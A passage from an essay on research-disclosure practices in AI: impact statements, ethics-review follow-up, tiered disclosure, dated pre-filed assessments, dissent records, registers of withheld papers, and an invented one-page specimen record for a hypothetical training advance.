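Several of these practices would give outsiders almost no evidence but could still do good. Suppose again that 300 of 1,000 teams weigh the consequences of their work, and that regular seminars on the subject lead another 200 to do so. An outsider who knows about the seminars should raise the estimated chance that any given team weighs the consequences from 30% to 50%, even without seeing a document from that team. But the outsider needs some independent reason to believe that the seminars change how people think.

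The Partnership suggests that authors write more about consequences when their contribution is larger, and concentrate on what their advance adds. A team that makes face recognition slightly more accurate could cite an existing account of surveillance and discuss only the effect of the extra accuracy. This would save time and remove much of the text that could appear in any paper. The Partnership worries that authors might play down their contribution to avoid the work. But authors also want reviewers to think the contribution is large, and a team that announces a breakthrough in its introduction will look inconsistent if it calls the same method a minor change in its impact statement.

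The Partnership acknowledges that a detailed list of misuses could give criminals a "roadmap". It suggests letting reviewers read the full discussion and having authors remove parts of it before publication. It also advises conferences not to judge a paper's danger only by the harms its authors admit, since authors would then learn to hide the worst ones.

Another of the Partnership's ideas is that company researchers could report any changes their employer made to a paper. If Google DeepMind's managers had removed an unfavourable comparison with a rival, readers would at least learn that someone had edited the results. But a company could hide such an edit by asking the authors to make it themselves, and the Partnership admits that it does not know how anyone would enforce the rule.

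Nishi and colleagues found that few authors changed their research after an ethics flag. They propose that authors who submit a rejected, flagged paper to another conference state in confidence what kind of concern a reviewer had raised, and whether they had changed the research or disputed the point. An independent ethics reviewer would then examine the concern. The ordinary reviewers would not learn about the earlier rejection, so it could not prejudice them against the paper.

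A careless team could still write "we dispute this" in a few seconds, but it would have to convince a specialist who knew what to look for. The team could also leave out the flag. ICLR's public archive would expose some of these omissions, but NeurIPS and ICML would have to share private records to do the same. Because the process is confidential, it would mainly help conferences. Outsiders would benefit only if the organisers published how many concerns authors had resolved.

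Nishi and colleagues also propose requiring authors to make an early ethics submission before they submit a full paper. Reviewers could question the data and experiments while the authors could still change them. Conferences that already struggle to find reviewers would have thousands more documents to read, and a team that made an unexpected discovery might have to wait months to publish it.

### Telling different readers different amounts

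Many of these proposals give some readers more information than others. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a four-level disclosure ladder. The ladder is meant to allow as much openness as possible without releasing dangerous details or trade secrets, and it includes a procedure for settling disputes about what is too dangerous to share.

Anthropic and OpenAI did something similar when they reported weaknesses in current encryption to the government but kept their methods from the public. Fixed disclosure levels would commit a developer before it knew whether a result was embarrassing. Without them, a company can withhold any awkward detail by calling it hazardous.

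Navaie's ladder is part of a larger code for research on AI safety, so it would not automatically apply to a paper on a faster training method. The code is meant to let others check the evidence for a claim, not to certify that any system is safe. In a small pilot, Navaie read ten papers on making AI systems safe and found a substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risk in nine, but no independent check of the central claim in any. Ten papers are too few to give a precise rate, and only one person scored them. Still, this is the pattern one would expect if authors readily add text that takes little effort but seldom arrange a test that somebody else controls.

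### Assessments filed before the results

A dated assessment would show when a team considered the consequences of its work, which DeepSeek's safety report left unclear. The team would write down the effects it expects, give the document to someone who records the date, and publish it later with the results.

Medicine and psychology have a similar practice called preregistration, in which researchers record their hypotheses and methods before they collect data. One company researcher whom Deng and colleagues interviewed was "a big fan" of it because it improved the work. A specialist in the same study suggested keeping every version of an impact assessment so researchers could see how their thinking had changed. Readers could also tell whether a warning was there from the start of the project or was added at a reviewer's request.

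Suppose that 300 of 1,000 teams are careful, and that half of the careful teams and a tenth of the careless ones voluntarily file a dated assessment. Then 150 careful teams and 70 careless ones would file, and the chance that a team that filed was careful would be about 68%, up from 30%. If a conference made filing compulsory, every team would file, and readers would again have to rely on the content of the assessments.

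Some of that content is more informative when it is dated. Before the experiments, a team can state what result would make it withhold the code or call in an outside reviewer. Keeping this commitment may be much harder than writing it, and readers can later compare it with what the team did. A careless team could protect itself by choosing a limit it would never reach, so someone who knows the field should review the limit first.

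Teams will not want to reveal a promising idea to their rivals months before publication. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the assessment, as Charles Hoskinson did with the title of Anthropic's lattice paper, and release the full text later. The full text would be much harder to guess than a title, especially if the team added a string of random characters.

A hash does not stop a team from writing five assessments with different predictions and releasing only the one that proved most accurate. The service that records the dates would therefore have to list every filing for each project. It would also have to accept corrections, because a good team will change its mind as it learns more.

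Filing early could also turn into another formality. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval before a study has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers. They want ethics reviewers to examine finished research as well. For AI papers, reviewers could pick a small random sample each year and ask the teams to explain how their assessments had affected the work. A team that had copied its assessment from a language model would struggle to do so. Stanford already plans to ask its grant holders for a yearly update.

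### Rejected options and dissent

A team could show that it weighed the harms it lists by recording the options it turned down and the reasons. "We considered delaying publication" is almost no evidence, because anybody can write it. Readers can check parts of a more specific statement, such as "We considered waiting six months, but two other groups have presented most of the method and expect to publish by August."

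Such a record would also show whether anyone had objected. If every team member had been required to fill in a box for concerns, the junior employee who kept quiet about the face-swapping algorithm might have written one down. The team leader, who had authority over the work, would then have had to answer it.

A company could invent a mild objection to make its discussions look like real debate. This is riskier if the dissenters sign the record, since they could later contradict a false account. But people who fear for their jobs may refuse to sign, and in a team of four even an anonymous objection is easy to trace. An employee could instead send the objection to an independent reviewer, who would confirm only that it existed and that the company had replied.

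Companies will worry more about the courts. If someone is harmed, a lawyer could use the record to argue that the team was reckless rather than negligent. The record could also help a team that acted sensibly, because its members could use it to show that their reasons were good at the time.

Legislators could encourage candour by limiting the use of such records in lawsuits. The United States protects some hospital reports on medical errors in this way, so that staff will discuss mistakes openly. However, an injured person may lose access to evidence about what the organisation knew. A narrower rule could protect the record of dissent while leaving test results and ordinary emails available to the courts.

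### A register of withheld work

If a company withholds a paper, outsiders have no document to examine. In a public register, each laboratory would report how many finished papers it had withheld, give a general reason for each, and set a date to reconsider the decision.

California law already applies this idea on a small scale. A company that redacts one of its required documents must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as it safely can, and must keep the full text for five years. A register would apply the same principle to whole papers.

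In the earlier example, readers saw Gemini win 10 of 12 published comparisons and did not know about eight others. If a register listed those eight but not their results, readers could work out that Gemini had won between 10 and 18 of the 20, or 50% to 90%. They would then know that the published papers could not settle Gemini's true share of wins.

Some entries would themselves be dangerous to publish. Any spy agency that read "Method for breaking a widely used encryption system" would learn that such a method exists. A laboratory could list these entries under a broad category, report them months later, or give the details only to a regulator. But it could abuse those exceptions, so an outside reader would need to inspect a sample of the hidden entries.

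A laboratory could also leave a paper out. This would be harder if the laboratory numbered every paper when scientists submitted it for internal approval, then published the totals. The numbering would add little work at Google DeepMind, where scientists reportedly needed several approvals. Managers could still tell a scientist not to write a paper, and no register of papers would record that.

### A specimen record

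A team could combine several of these practices in a document of one or two pages. In this invented example, four researchers have an idea for teaching a language model to reason at lower cost. They file an assessment before their main experiments and complete it before publication.

| Entry | Filed on 2 March | Added on 15 June |
|---|---|---|
| Advance | May cut the cost of this training from $200,000 to about $130,000 | Cuts it to $50,000 |
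| Who benefits | Universities that cannot afford to train their own models | Two universities have asked for the code |
| Main danger | Criminals could retrain an open model to help them break into computers | A retrained model solved 14 of 50 hacking exercises, up from 9 |
| Limit | At 20 of 50, we will withhold the code and consult an outside reviewer | Not reached, but we consulted one because the saving was larger than we expected |
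| Options rejected | None yet | Releasing everything now, because defenders have had no time to prepare. Keeping the method secret, because two other groups are close to it |
| Dissent | None | One of us wanted to withhold the code for a year. The others thought that rivals would publish sooner |
| Decision | Wait for the tests | Publish the paper now and the code in 90 days |
| Who can confirm this | The service that dated the filing | The reviewer, and two makers of open models who are testing defences |

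A language model could write a convincing version of this table in a minute, including the disagreement. It could not easily give the first column a genuine date in March, or get a named reviewer and two companies to confirm things that never happened. The entry on benefits takes the least effort to write, since the same benefits would appear in the paper's introduction anyway.

In March the team expected to save about a third of the cost, but by June it had saved three quarters. This mistaken forecast is useful evidence because a record written afterwards would probably have left it out. The larger saving also gave the team a reason to think again, and readers can see that it consulted a reviewer although its own rule did not require it.

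Readers may still disagree with the decision. A skilled criminal might be able to rebuild the code from the paper within a week, in which case the 90 days protect people only from less skilled criminals. The limit of 20 exercises may be too generous. But a critic can now dispute a number and a stated reason, and can ask the reviewer whether the team took the objection seriously.

Publishing the full record could cause harm if it described the hacking exercises, so the team publishes only the scores and shows the reviewer the rest. Testing a retrained model might also take one researcher a week, which is a small part of a project lasting several months but a large burden on a student with a minor improvement to an old algorithm. Under the Partnership's rule of proportion, that student could write two sentences and cite someone else's assessment of the same kind of method.
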